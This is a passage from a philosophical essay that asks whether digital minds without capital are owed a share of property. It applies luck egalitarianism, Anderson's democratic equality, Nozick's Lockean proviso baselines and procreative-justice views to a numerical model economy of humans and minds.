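The auction covers only external resources, but abilities are arbitrary too, so one could also give everyone an equal share in everybody's time. Dworkin rejected this as "the slavery of the talented", and *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (Arneson 1989) accepts his objection. Suppose a mind could earn 10 a day and a human 1, and each owns half of the mind's time and half of the human's. Each then has claims worth 5.5 a day. The human can buy a whole day off for 1 and have 4.5 left. A day off costs the mind 10, so it must work for nearly half the day even if it buys nothing else. The scheme would also violate the self-ownership that digital minds have in this case.

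*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes an auction of this kind for AI agents. The agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, proprietary datasets and priority in running tasks. Each human user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent would spend on their behalf. The result would pass the envy test if no user preferred another user's resources and unspent currency to their own.

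This proposal gives equal budgets to the human users, not to the agents. That makes sense if the agents only represent those users. But if the agents were digital minds with claims of their own, they could run an auction that is fair to the humans and still own nothing.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that more capable agents may bid more cleverly, so equal budgets might not remove unfair advantages. The same could happen in an auction between humans and digital minds, probably to the humans' disadvantage. Each mind that arrived after the auction would also have a case for holding it again.

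### Insurance against being created without capital

Even an equal auction does not keep people equal for long, because some fall ill and others have skills that nobody wants. Dworkin wanted a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", as quoted in a review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000). People who choose to save should end up with more than people who choose to spend, but no one should have more because they were born with greater talents.

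Dworkin's solution was insurance. If everyone can buy cover on the same terms, any policy a person buys is part of their bundle, and anyone who declines cover has taken a gamble. But nobody can buy insurance before birth against being born with few talents. Dworkin therefore asked what cover people would have bought if they had all been equally likely to suffer the misfortune. He argued that the state should collect the premiums as taxes and pay the benefits that this cover would have provided.

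One can imagine a similar insurance policy against being created without capital. In the model economy with 2,500 minds, each human receives 5 and each mind 0.2, and the 2,600 buyers would not know which position they will occupy. A modest policy might raise every mind's income to 0.3. This would cost 250 in total, or 2.5 per human, which is half of a human's income. Full cover would equalize incomes at about 0.38, and each human would pay about 4.6.

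Buyers who dislike risk would want full cover if it did not affect production. But owners who expected to lose 92% of their income from capital would have little reason to build more, so buyers might well prefer a cheaper policy. Insurance normally collects small premiums from many people to help an unlucky few. Here 25 out of every 26 buyers are unlucky, so the lucky one must pay a great deal for each of the others to gain a little.

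The payout also depends on what the policy insures against. In the case with only 100 minds, where all incomes are equal, a policy against low income would pay nothing, while a policy against lacking capital would divide the capital equally.

The course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) raise two objections to hypothetical insurance. The first is that someone who never had the chance to buy a policy has not made a choice about it, so the policy cannot turn brute luck into option luck. This seems correct, and hypothetical insurance is better understood as a way to set a fair level of compensation than as a way to make people responsible for their position. The second is that the typical policy might pay too little to cover a badly disabled person's needs. Similarly, a policy that most buyers found sensible might not cover the running costs of an unusually expensive digital mind.

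Digital minds add a further difficulty because, if people's own preferences determine how much insurance they would buy, a creator could design minds that care little about money and would buy almost none. Using the average buyer's choice would not help much when most buyers have the same design. To avoid this, buyers would need to be ignorant of their own tastes as well as their position, which makes the thought experiment much more like Rawls's original position.

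### Could the mind have been luckier?

One might deny that a digital mind's poor start is a matter of luck. A lottery winner is lucky because the same person could have lost. But perhaps a mind built to process invoices could not have been anything else, since a very different design would have produced a different mind. Philosophers use the term "constitutive luck" for luck in what kind of person one is. Latus (2003) reports in *Constitutive Luck* that Susan Hurley, Nicholas Rescher and Daniel Statman have all argued that the idea is incoherent.

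Rawls compared natural talents to the results of a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutive Luck* explains the objection that a lottery needs players who exist before the draw. If the prizes are people's essential properties, the players would have to be "bare selves" that exist before they have any such properties.

The entry accepts this point but denies that it makes Rawls's natural lottery incoherent. Even if a person had to come from a particular sperm and egg, genetic changes before or after conception could have altered their abilities. They could also have grown up in a society that valued those abilities differently. So anyone could probably have been as well off as anyone else.

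The reply seems especially convincing for digital minds that lack capital. A creator could start the same program at the same moment with or without a share in a data centre. The share is not part of the mind, so lacking it is bad luck in the ordinary sense, assuming the creator would have made the mind either way. The reply is less certain for abilities, because further training might improve the same mind or replace it with another, depending on how much the training changed it.

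The date of creation is also a difficult case. If a creator stores a design in 2030 and first runs it in 2040, it is unclear whether an earlier start would have produced the same mind. If it would have, the mind was unlucky to arrive after others had taken the land.

Hurley also argued, in an exchange with Arneson, that the aim of neutralising luck can neither specify nor justify an equal distribution. Suppose two people live on separate islands, one fertile and one barren, and a passing stranger dumps enough fertiliser on the barren island to make the two people equally well off. Neither controlled this, so their equality is as much a matter of luck as their earlier inequality was. Similarly, if a government gave every digital mind four units of capital, the minds would be lucky to have such a government.

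Luck egalitarians reply to Hurley that they assume equality as the default rather than deriving it from luck, and use the distinction between choice and luck to decide which departures from equality are unjust. This answers her objection, but it makes the view less persuasive to people who do not already favour equality. Nozick could agree that digital minds were unlucky and still deny that anyone owed them anything.

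Giving every mind an equal chance of success might not be enough either. Peter Vallentyne thinks justice requires equal initial prospects, not compensation for all later bad luck. A creator could meet this requirement by holding a fair draw in which one mind in 100 received a fortune and the rest received nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a caste society that assigns babies to castes by lottery, and doubts whether the lottery makes that society any less unjust. If the same doubt applies here, the draw would do little to justify leaving 99 minds with nothing.

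### What to equalise when some minds live cheaply

Among humans, equal resources and equal welfare often require similar distributions, but they may require very different ones when some of the claimants are digital minds. Suppose 100 humans and 10,000 minds share 2,000 units of output, and that a human needs 1 unit to live while a mind needs 0.1. Equal resources would give everyone about 0.2 units, which is twice what a mind needs but only a fifth of what a human needs, so the humans would starve.

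Now suppose that welfare depends on how many times over someone can meet their basic needs. Equal welfare would then give each human about 1.8 units of output and each mind about 0.18, which is 1.8 times what each needs. Maximising total welfare would give everything to the minds, because a unit of output raises a mind's welfare ten times as much as a human's.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds multiply quickly, an equal basic income for all would have to fall below what humans need to survive. If payments instead went wherever they did the most good, most of the money would go to minds with low living costs. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that avoiding both results would require either favouring humans over minds with at least equal moral status and greater need, or limiting how fast digital minds can reproduce.

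The Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that paying humans more need not be discrimination. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else. A luck egalitarian could add that humans did not choose to have bodies that are expensive to feed and house. This reply seems good, but it supports only payments that meet needs, not the much larger gap that private ownership produces.

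A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary, which gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources, because it thinks faster, feels more intense pleasure, never grows bored with its pleasures or wants only things that are easy to provide. Such minds would have the strongest claims to resources if the aim were to maximise welfare. But if a super-beneficiary gets ten times as much well-being from each unit as a human, equalising welfare would give it only a tenth of a human's share. Egalitarians about welfare therefore have less reason than utilitarians to fear that such minds would take everything, though a large enough number of them could still use up most resources.

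Equal welfare has the opposite weakness. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, such a mind is perfectly well off with no property, and nobody owes it anything. Creators could therefore avoid owing compensation by making workers who are easily satisfied.

Minds with expensive tastes raise a problem that Dworkin and Cohen debated in the human case. If equality requires equal welfare, people who enjoy only champagne are entitled to more resources than people who enjoy beer. Dworkin thought this was unfair to people with modest tastes. He preferred to give everyone equal resources and hold them responsible for living within their means. Cohen replied that many expensive tastes are bad luck, and that people who cannot enjoy cheap hobbies through no choice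 of their own should be compensated.

Cohen's argument is stronger for a new digital mind than for most humans, because the mind played no part in forming its tastes. But accepting it would also let a creator make a mind that enjoys only the fastest processors and then make everyone else pay for them. If resources were divided equally, the contented mind and the extravagant one would get the same share whatever their creators intended. This seems an important practical advantage, especially since nobody can reliably measure a digital mind's welfare.

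Cohen later limited the claim to compensation in a way that would matter for minds trained to prefer servitude. To explain why religious believers should not be compensated for feelings of guilt, he suggested that a burden is not bad luck if the person would choose to keep it. By that test, a mind designed to want to own nothing would not be suffering bad luck. Cohen was thinking of convictions that people hold as their own. The test as stated also covers desires that a company installed for profit, though he might not have extended the idea to them.

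Arneson thought that neither equal resources nor equal welfare is the right measure of equality. If Smith and Jones have equal resources but Smith must spend most of his on expensive crutches, it seems forced to call them equal. But if two people with equal resources gamble against each other and one loses everything, it would be wrong to insist on restoring their equal welfare, because the loser chose to play.

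Arneson therefore proposed equal opportunity for welfare. He represents everything a person could do with their life as a decision tree, with each path leading to some expected level of welfare. Two people have equal opportunity if their best paths are equally good, their second-best paths are equally good, and so on. They must also be equally able to find and follow these paths, or have options that make up for any difference in ability, unless they are responsible for that difference.

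In the model economy with 10,000 minds, a human who works and collects rent can get 10.1 units, while a mind that works can get only 0.1. Even if welfare depends only on basic needs and the mind needs a tenth as much, the human's best path is about ten times as good. The mind could not close the gap by being more prudent. But if a super-beneficiary got 101 times as much welfare from each unit as a human does, its best path would already be as good as the human's, although it owned nothing. So Arneson's proposal handles choice well but can still allow very unequal property.

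Arneson would also consider what it takes to change a preference. In his view, people with expensive tastes should receive at least enough compensation that reasonable efforts to adapt would make them as well off as others. A digital mind might be able to remove an expensive taste with an hour of retraining, in which case it could claim little more than the cost of that hour. This limit would be reasonable for a taste in processors, but much less so for a desire to be free.

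It may be possible to combine the measures. In the example with an output of 2,000, meeting everyone's basic needs would take 1,100. Dividing the remaining 900 equally would bring each human's total to about 1.09 and each mind's to about 0.19. Everyone would survive, nobody would gain from having extravagant tastes, and a creator could not cancel a mind's claim by making it easy to please. The arrangement would still depend on a rough judgement of what each kind of mind needs.

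Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the conflict could be much milder in a very rich world. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, total welfare might be almost as high as possible, and humans might do over 90% as well as if they owned everything. The Forum post criticizes them for not explaining why humans would lose so little. Presumably they think extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich, which may be true of food and housing but less true of land or political influence.

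### Equality as a relation between people

Anderson rejects the project of compensating people for bad luck. She thinks egalitarians should aim to end oppression, "which by definition is socially imposed", and to create a community whose members relate as equals. Actual egalitarian movements have fought slavery, caste and racial hierarchy, but she thinks luck egalitarians focus instead on people with expensive hobbies or gloomy temperaments.

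Anderson also argues that compensating people for bad luck is disrespectful, because it bases their claims on the idea that they are inferior to others and encourages officials to judge how responsibly they have lived. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff similarly worries about "shameful revelations", such as having to prove to an official that one has no talent.

This objection is convincing against compensation for low ability, but weaker against compensation for lack of property. To receive a share of land rents, a digital mind would only have to show that it had received no share before, not that it was stupid or unhappy. Having received no share doesn't reflect badly on it.

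People who lose everything through their own choices pose a harder problem for luck egalitarians. A digital mind that gambled away a fair starting share might be unable to pay for electricity and have to stop running. A strict luck egalitarian would say that justice did not entitle it to help. Most luck egalitarians reject this conclusion in human cases and support compulsory insurance, which Anderson considers paternalistic. Marc Fleurbaey discusses a motorcyclist who crashes without a helmet, and holds that justice requires helping people who end up very badly off even when they knew the risk.

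Anderson's alternative, which she calls democratic equality, guarantees all law-abiding citizens effective access to the social conditions of their freedom at all times. On this view, a class that owns nothing would be a serious concern if its members depended on owners for permission to live and work. A mind that must please the owner of its processor to keep running is not that owner's equal, even if the pay is good. Anderson would not need to settle whether the mind could have been luckier or whether the owner had earned the processor.

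But democratic equality might not require equal capital. Suppose the law guaranteed every mind a processor, a vote and the freedom to leave any employer. If the owners' wealth gave them no power over the minds, Anderson could accept a human receiving far more than a mind. A luck egalitarian would still object, because the mind did nothing to deserve having less. In practice, it may be hard for 100 humans to own everything without gaining power over 10,000 minds, so the two views could support many of the same reforms.

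Anderson's view concerns what citizens owe one another. It supports strong claims for digital minds once they are citizens, but its implications are less clear for minds that a state refuses to make citizens. Luck egalitarians can object to the refusal itself, since no mind chooses to be digital.

Some luck egalitarians reply that social standing is one of the goods people should have equally, which would bring much of Anderson's concern into their own theory. Others think the two sides are asking different questions. On this view, it may be unfair that some people die young and others live long, even if nobody could have prevented it and nobody has failed in a duty.

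Luck egalitarians also object that Anderson's democratic equality gives little guidance on inequality among people who already stand as equals. Suppose every mind has a secure income of 0.2, every human has 5, and there are 500 units left to distribute. If giving the units to either group would not affect anyone's freedom or standing, Anderson's view provides no reason to prefer the minds. Anderson could raise the guaranteed minimum until the minds received most of the money. But then careful minds and humans would have to keep paying for those who repeatedly wasted their share, which is the kind of unfairness that led Dworkin and Arneson to distinguish choice from luck.

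## Whether a mind that need not have existed is made worse off by others' ownership

A luck egalitarian compares a digital mind with the humans around it and finds that it has less. Nozick instead compares it with how it would have fared if nobody had turned unowned things into property. The situation used for comparison is called the baseline. The right baseline is not obvious for a mind that runs on somebody's machine and would probably never have existed without one.

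### What Nozick counts as making someone worse off

John Locke thought people could take things from nature as long as they left "enough and as good" for others. *Anarchy, State and Utopia* sets out an argument that a strict reading of this condition would rule out permanent property altogether. Suppose Z is the first person to find nothing useful left to take. Y, who took the last thing, made Z worse off, so Y had no right to take it. But then X, who took the thing before that, left Y with nothing that Y could rightfully take, so X had no right either. The same reasoning rules out every earlier taking, back to that of A, the first owner.

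When someone fences a field, other people lose the chance to make it their own, and they also lose the freedom to walk across it or graze animals on it. Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso counts only the second loss, so under it digital minds could not complain merely because they arrived too late to claim any land.

Harm from competition does not violate the proviso either. If someone appropriates materials, makes goods from them and undercuts an existing seller, the seller has no complaint under the proviso. By the same reasoning, the first 100 minds could not use it to object when later arrivals lower their wage. An owner whose appropriation would otherwise violate the proviso may keep the property by compensating the people it harms.

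Three of Nozick's cases show how the proviso works. Someone who appropriates the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for the water. The same limit applies if he owns one of many water holes and all the others happen to dry up. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway off it as a trespasser. But Nozick thinks a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on the researcher's own terms, even if people need it to live, because they can still get the same chemicals and are no worse off than if the researcher had never made the drug.

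Some libertarians would drop the proviso. Edward Feser argues that taking an unowned thing cannot wrong anyone, because nobody had a right to it. His argument may seem especially persuasive when the supposed victim is a digital mind that did not exist at the time. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, replies that everyone is free to pick fruit from an unowned tree, but that this does not determine what someone must do to end everyone else's freedom to pick it. Letting the first claimant end that freedom unconditionally is a moral position that needs its own defence.

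### A castaway or a patient without the drug

The hardware a digital mind runs on is more like the drug than the water hole. People made it, mostly from common materials, and its owner did not take it from a mind that would otherwise have used it. If the researcher may withhold the drug, it seems the owner may withhold the hardware.

The minds' hardware may be as artificial as the drug, but Nozick's verdict on the drug depends on other people being able to get the chemicals. In the model economy, humans own all 400 units of capital, which presumably include mines, factories and power stations. A mind that earns 1 could save up for the materials to make its own hardware, but a mind that earns 0.1 could not.

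A mind already running on someone's machine is in much the same position as the castaway. It is there through no fault of its own, and leaving would kill it, or at least stop it from running, unless another owner took it in. Another owner usually will in an ordinary market, so the castaway case becomes relevant when nobody will, as in the earlier example where the economy had 22,500 minds and the wage fell too low to cover their electricity. If the proviso protects those minds, the owners must keep them all running. Each human's income would then be 7.5, instead of the 10 it would be if 12,500 of the minds shut down.

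A footnote in Nozick's text gives the owners a possible answer. He says the case would be different if one water hole stayed full because its owner had taken special precautions. Someone who built a data centre might claim the same credit. According to the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, the proviso may not clearly apply to a cabin that a hiker needs to survive, even though the hiker's position seems like the castaway's, because somebody had to build the cabin, unlike the island.

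A mind that wants new hardware therefore seems comparable to the patient, and a mind that faces eviction to the castaway. These comparisons do not settle what the owner owes, because Nozick judges each case against what would have happened without the owner. The castaway could have stayed on the island, whereas the patient would have had no drug. A digital mind facing eviction shares features of both cases. It needs the machine to stay alive, as the castaway needs the island, but without private owners the machine would probably not exist.

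### Four baselines and their verdicts

Nozick saw the difficulty and asked, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" He said the question needed more investigation than he could give it. The table shows how much depends on the answer. It applies four baselines, with two versions of the third, to the model economy with 10,000 minds, each earning 0.1, and assumes that 100 of the 400 units of capital are unimproved land.

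| Baseline | What the mind would have | Is a mind that earns 0.1 worse off than this? |
|---|---|---|
| The mind never exists | Nothing | No, if its life is worth living |
| The mind exists, but nobody owns anything | No hardware to run on | No |
| A decent share of resources, if this means enough to cover running costs | 0.1 | No, but only just |
| An equal share of the land | About 0.125 | Yes |
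| All capital belongs to everybody in common | About 0.2 | Yes |

The first baseline, never having existed, is the easiest for owners to satisfy. If a mind's life is worth living, no distribution of property leaves it worse off than if it had never existed. The same argument would excuse almost any treatment of the mind, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument.

Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, considers what would happen if the owner, rather than the digital mind, had never existed. On this version of the proviso, an owner must leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been in that case. Suppose someone claims a pond and thereby prevents overfishing. Most people gain in the long run, but anyone who wants fish only for the next few weeks loses, so the claim fails. Spafford concludes that practically nobody owns any natural resources. A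 digital mind that exists for one short task would be much like the person who wants fish only for a few weeks, because it would stop running before conservation brought any benefit. The implications for a processor are less clear, because it might not exist if its builder had never existed.

The second baseline is closer to Nozick's own, but philosophers disagree about how to read his. In *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, Josh Milburn distinguishes a world in which nobody owns anything from a world in which one particular thing has no owner. Milburn thinks Nozick meant the first, because under the second, a person who claimed a forest and sold cheap timber would owe compensation to the existing loggers, which Nozick would surely reject.

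Whether ownership makes a digital mind worse off depends heavily on what we compare the actual world with. A world without any property would develop very slowly and might never produce a processor, so a digital mind could hardly be worse off in the actual world than in that one. But if we imagine the actual world with one change, that nobody owns the processor the mind runs on, then the mind could use it without paying rent. Compared with that world, the owner's claim would make the mind worse off for as long as it had to pay.

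Natural Rights Libertarian treats any baseline that comes from comparing entire property systems as arbitrary. It would instead base help for the innocent poor on the same right of self-preservation that justifies property. A digital mind might do better under this approach, because it too needs external things to survive.

The third baseline is a fair share of natural resources, which nobody made. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) accept full self-ownership, as Nozick does, but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. They accept as a minimum that people must leave others a decent share, perhaps enough for a life worth living, but they think this requirement is too weak. They argue that if natural resources could give everyone a wonderful life, one person should not be free to ruin most of them and leave everyone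 else with a merely decent life.

Steiner and Vallentyne prefer a proviso that requires equally valuable shares, adjusted when newcomers arrive. Ten people who divide natural resources worth 90 units may take nine each. If 20 more people appear, the fair share falls to three, and the first ten must give up the excess or pay compensation. On this view, nobody has a duty to create a new person, but anyone who exists has a full claim.

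In the model economy, the humans' ownership of the land violates this proviso, but sharing the land's earnings equally would do little to close the income gap. With 10,000 minds, the land earns 250, or about 0.025 for each human and mind. A mind's income would rise to about 0.125, while each human would still receive about 7.5, mostly from machines. Steiner and Vallentyne leave open a broader version that also counts artefacts. Under that version, heirs could not keep a gift of machines that gave them more than an equal share while others had less.

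Steiner and Vallentyne also disagree with the philosopher Axel Gosseries about disadvantages that nobody caused. Suppose the world is cooling naturally, and a later person would need all 100 units of oil to be as well off as an earlier one. Gosseries reads the proviso as letting the earlier person burn 50 units, because that person did not cause the cold. Steiner and Vallentyne say the earlier person must leave all 100, because what matters is the value of each person's whole share. A digital mind's dependence on hardware resembles the cold in that most owners did not cause it. Gosseries's reading would therefore not require them to compensate for it, but on Steiner and Vallentyne's view, a mind with unusually expensive needs might have to receive more resources for its share to be equal.

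The fourth baseline comes from G. A. Cohen, who accused Nozick of considering too few alternatives. Nozick compares private property with a world in which things stay unowned, and people are clearly better off with private property. But people could also have owned the world jointly, or divided it differently. If another system would have given someone more, the fact that they are better off than in a world without property does not show that private property treats them fairly.

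With 22,500 minds, common ownership would give each mind about 0.13 in wages and rent, so none would have to shut down. A mind that cannot pay for its electricity under private ownership could therefore blame the ownership system rather than a shortage of output.

Nobody could satisfy a proviso that compared each person's position with the one they would have under the system best for them. Common ownership would cut a human's capital income from 10 to about 0.1, so the humans could complain about it just as the minds complain about private property. Cohen's baseline needs a further rule for choosing among systems. One obvious rule is to choose the system whose worst-off members do best, which is close to Rawls's difference principle.

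### What latecomers gain from earlier owners

In a passage quoted by DBx, the philosopher David Schmidtz argues that appropriation usually increases the total amount of goods, and that latecomers get most of the benefits. He rejects the assumption that the first owners took the good things and left little of value for others. The settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607 had plenty of land to claim, but few people today would trade places with them. Milburn quotes a similar passage, which adds that people now live several decades longer than those settlers did.

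The argument is even stronger for digital minds in one respect. A human could have survived in 1607, but a digital mind needs chip factories and power stations, which exist only because earlier people saved, invested and invented. Nozick also suggests that private property helps unpopular people find work, because they do not have to persuade any one person or small group to hire them. This could matter a lot to a digital mind that most humans disliked.

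But human latecomers became richer largely because capital and knowledge grew faster than the number of workers. In the model economy, the number of minds grows while capital stays fixed, and the 10,000 minds have nothing left after paying their running costs. So Schmidtz's argument applies to digital minds only if capital grows at least as fast as their number.

Another objection, from an essay at Econlib, is that people without property have lost the chance to acquire it by claiming what no one owns. Making them richer does not restore that chance. Nozick deliberately excluded this loss from the proviso, and it seems minor for a digital mind, which could hardly build a processor from unclaimed raw materials. Losing an ordinary income from capital seems much more serious.

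Schmidtz's argument also justifies private ownership but does not show how much the owners should keep. A society could leave the machines privately owned and still tax the rent. Kogelmann (2018), in *Enough and as Good*, uses a formal model to argue that, under plausible assumptions, a weak proviso serves left-libertarians' aims better than one requiring equal shares. Schmidtz, in *Institution of Property*, also warns that justifying original appropriation does not justify expropriation, and describes histories of violent expropriation as tragedies for everybody.

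### Wild animals and minds made to order

Milburn accepts that Nozick's proviso is easy for owners to satisfy when the people affected share in the wealth that property creates. But wild animals get almost none of that wealth. If they have rights, as Milburn believes, ownership that harms them may easily leave them worse off than they would be in a world without property.

Milburn gives the example of Kiribati, a country of low-lying Pacific islands that rising seas may cover. A human resident has already benefited from property, so the proviso might require only transport to somewhere like Australia and a little money. A reed warbler from the same islands has received no such benefits, so owners whose property contributes to climate change would have to make sure it reached a habitat better than its old one, to make up for the stress of the move.

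This claim holds for warblers because they lived well before anyone owned anything, when digital minds did not yet exist. So a proviso that Nozick expected to matter only in catastrophes could protect a bird quite strongly but hardly protect a digital mind, even a far more intelligent one. The contrast with digital minds is an inference from Milburn's argument.

Domestic animals are a closer comparison. Milburn imagines Helen, a border collie, whose breed would not exist without property in dogs and sheep. We can still compare her life with that of a similar animal in a world without property, perhaps a wolf or a dingo. The comparison is harder for Ellie, a laying hen, because breeders have changed hens so much that she lays ten times as many eggs as her nearest counterpart would and has brittle bones as a result. Milburn concludes that no counterpart is similar enough, so the proviso cannot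 protect Ellie, although her basic rights still can.

A mind designed to process invoices seems to be in Ellie's position. A detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer might be more like Helen, since one could compare its life with an ordinary human's in a world without property. The brain copy could then claim at least what a forager would have had, while the invoice mind could claim nothing. This difference seems wrong if both minds have the same moral status. Milburn's method would also let creators weaken a mind's claims by making it less like anything that nature produced. For these reasons, it does not seem a good way to set a digital mind's share.

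### Whether existence can count as payment

An owner might say that a digital mind has already received a large benefit by being created. The mind would not exist without other people's capital, so perhaps it cannot object to the terms of its creation.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem supports this reply. Kavka points out in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* that the conditions in which parents have children heavily influence which people will exist. If a society uses up its natural resources, it changes when people meet and conceive. The people who suffer from the shortage two centuries later would probably never have been born under a more careful policy. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off.

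The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Kavka's example of a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave for $50,000. The child has a life worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have had no child, or almost certainly a different one. So the contract does not make this child worse off, yet nearly everyone agrees with Kavka that the couple has done something outrageous.

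A digital mind's poverty is easier to avoid than the slave child's condition, because a creator could presumably give the same mind some capital. If the couple had refused the contract and conceived later, they would have had a different child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Boonin excuses creators only when the flaw in a life worth living is unavoidable for that particular person. His position would not excuse leaving a digital mind poor when its creator could have given the same mind more. Some of David Heyd's writing suggests that creators are excused as long as they had the option of not creating the person at all, which might excuse leaving the mind poor.

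The creator could still say, "I would not have made you on better terms." In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza consider someone who builds a robot with human-level intelligence, later decides to stop paying its $10 monthly upkeep in order to buy a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare this to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old to save money for a boat, and who would never have had the child if they had known they would have to support it until 18. The child may owe its existence to its parents, but that does not entitle them to kill it.

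These examples are convincing, but they involve slavery and killing, whereas a digital mind in the model economy owns itself and complains that it has no capital. Many philosophers explain Kavka's slave child case by saying that the couple violated the child's right not to be a slave. A critic who wants to use that explanation here must first show that a new mind has a right to some capital, which is the point in dispute. Kavka's case shows that bringing someone into existence does not cancel their rights, but it does not show what rights a new mind has.

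Parfit also questioned the rights-based explanation. Someone who is glad to be alive and could not have existed otherwise would perhaps waive the right, just as doctors may assume that an unconscious patient would agree to life-saving surgery. This reply is weaker when the same mind could have existed on better terms, since it would have had no reason to waive the right.

Another explanation is that the couple exploits the child. This has the advantage of not condemning enslaved parents who have a child knowing it will also be a slave. It would also distinguish a firm that profits by filling its machines with destitute minds from a poor mind that makes a copy of itself and shares what little it has.

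Shulman and Bostrom point out that once digital minds exist, the complications about benefiting or harming people by creating them no longer apply. Suppose an owner is deciding whether to raise the rent on the processor a mind runs on. Unless the rent is so high that the mind stops running, the same mind will exist tomorrow either way, and the higher rent will make it worse off in the ordinary sense. The fact that it might never have existed is no more relevant than when a landlord raises a human tenant's rent.

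This seems correct for minds that already exist, but a rule announced in advance will affect which minds people create. If the law required creators to ensure every new mind received 0.2 from its work, they would create 2,500 minds instead of 10,000. The other 7,500 would never exist, so nobody could complain on their behalf that the rule had left them worse off. Someone who thinks good lives make the world better might still regret their absence. That would be a reason to want more minds, but it wouldn't show that existing minds had already received their share of capital.

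### Which disagreements depend on the baseline

Nozick, Steiner and Vallentyne all accept self-ownership and voluntary exchange. Most of their dispute about whether humans may own all the land would disappear if they also agreed on the baseline, the situation against which we judge whether the minds are worse off. The baseline matters in the same way for Gauthier, who holds that the market is a morally free zone only if people's endowments satisfy a similar proviso. Humans' endowments easily satisfy it if the minds would otherwise have had no hardware, but not if the minds would otherwise have had an equal share of the land.

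The dispute with luck egalitarians is more fundamental, because they mainly compare people with one another rather than with how the same people would otherwise have fared. Calling equality their baseline would only restate the disagreement. Claims for stolen property depend on past events as well as on how well off the victims would otherwise have been. People who agree on the baseline may still disagree about economics, such as whether taxing machines would eventually lower the minds' wages.

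The choice of baseline can also favour humans over digital minds. In a world where nobody owned anything, a human could gather food and find shelter, so Nozick's proviso gives humans a low but real minimum. A digital mind would have nothing to run on, so the same rule gives it no minimum. If the minds later bought all the capital and humans had no property, the minds would owe every human at least the equivalent of a forager's life, even though humans had owed them nothing.

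## Who owes a new mind a starting share, and how many shares there are

Suppose everyone accepted the most generous baseline, which gives a new digital mind a claim to an equal share of all capital. Someone would have to give up that share, and its size would depend on how many other minds had the same claim.

In the model economy with 10,000 minds, if the 400 units of capital were split equally, each of the 10,100 beings would own about 0.04 units. Output would stay at 2,000, but each human's income would fall from 10 to about 0.099, while each mind's would rise from 0.1 to about 0.199.

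Giving every mind a share also rewards whoever makes more minds. If one mind makes 100 copies of itself and each copy gets a share, the group's income from capital rises from 0.099 to almost 10, while everybody else's falls by about half a percent. A firm could also collect a share for every mind it made if, as Assadi expects, companies train minds that willingly hand over what they earn.

In the original example, creation stopped at 10,000 minds because the wage had fallen to the running cost of 0.1. If each new mind also brought in a share of the rent, creation would stay profitable until there were nearly 40,000. Each mind would then receive 0.05 in wages and 0.05 in rent and spend all of it on running costs, and each human would have 0.05. The transfer would have paid for nearly 30,000 more minds without making any mind better off than before.

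### Minds that appear by themselves and minds that somebody makes

Steiner and Vallentyne start their theory with people who appear fully grown and whom nobody caused to exist. Digital minds may resemble these people in being able to work from their first day, but somebody does cause them to exist. When Steiner and Vallentyne add procreation to the theory, they reach a different conclusion about who must pay.

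Suppose two people share natural resources worth 60 units, so that each has a right to 30. If one of them uses up 20 units, that person cannot demand half of the remaining 40, because the right was only to an equal share at the start. Steiner and Vallentyne treat deliberately creating a third person the same way. The newcomer also has a right to 30 units, and the creator must provide all of them, which leaves the creator with nothing and the bystander with 30. If natural forces had made the third person's arrival inevitable, each of the three would get 20.

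The legal philosopher Eric Rakowski reached a similar view in *Equal Justice* (1991). *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford, 2023) quotes his remark that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". Rakowski argues that particular people are responsible for them, so it is unjust to make everyone else accept less after resources have been divided fairly. He also holds people responsible for children they have through carelessness. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose faulty script started 1,000 minds overnight would be as liable as one who started them on purpose.

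In the model economy, a rule of this kind would sharply limit the number of minds. Each human starts with four units of capital. If the starting share is based on all capital, a human who creates one mind owes it all four units, so the whole stock is enough for only 100 minds. Providing for 10,000 would take 40,000 units, a hundred times what exists. If the share is based only on land, the creator owes each mind one unit, which could be given as machines of equal value, but 10,000 minds would still need 25 times the existing capital.

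The limit would be looser if creators built more capital. In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, Olsaretti quotes the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's example of a million people on a spaceship with a million grains of manna, the only resource in their new world. They may have two million children, provided they invest enough to have at least two million grains to distribute when the children come of age. If creators in the model economy built four new machines for every mind, 10,000 minds would each earn about 1 in wages and another 1 from their machines. The humans would receive about 1 each, the same as when there were only 100 minds.

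It also matters to whom the creator owes this debt. Vallentyne's *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (2002) argues that parents, as parents, owe their child only a life worth living. They owe everyone else a guarantee that the child's claim to equality will not leave others worse off. The child can still claim equal prospects, but from people in general. This seems the better arrangement for a digital mind, which would get its share from the public. The public would then recover the cost from the creator, and it has more legal resources than the mind to do so.

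### When other people should help to pay

Children also benefit people other than their parents, for instance by working and paying taxes when they grow up. The philosophers Paula Casal and Andrew Williams coined the name Parental Provision for the view that parents alone should pay for their children's shares. As Elford notes, Casal and Williams accept that parents who benefit others by having children do not necessarily impose a cost on those people.

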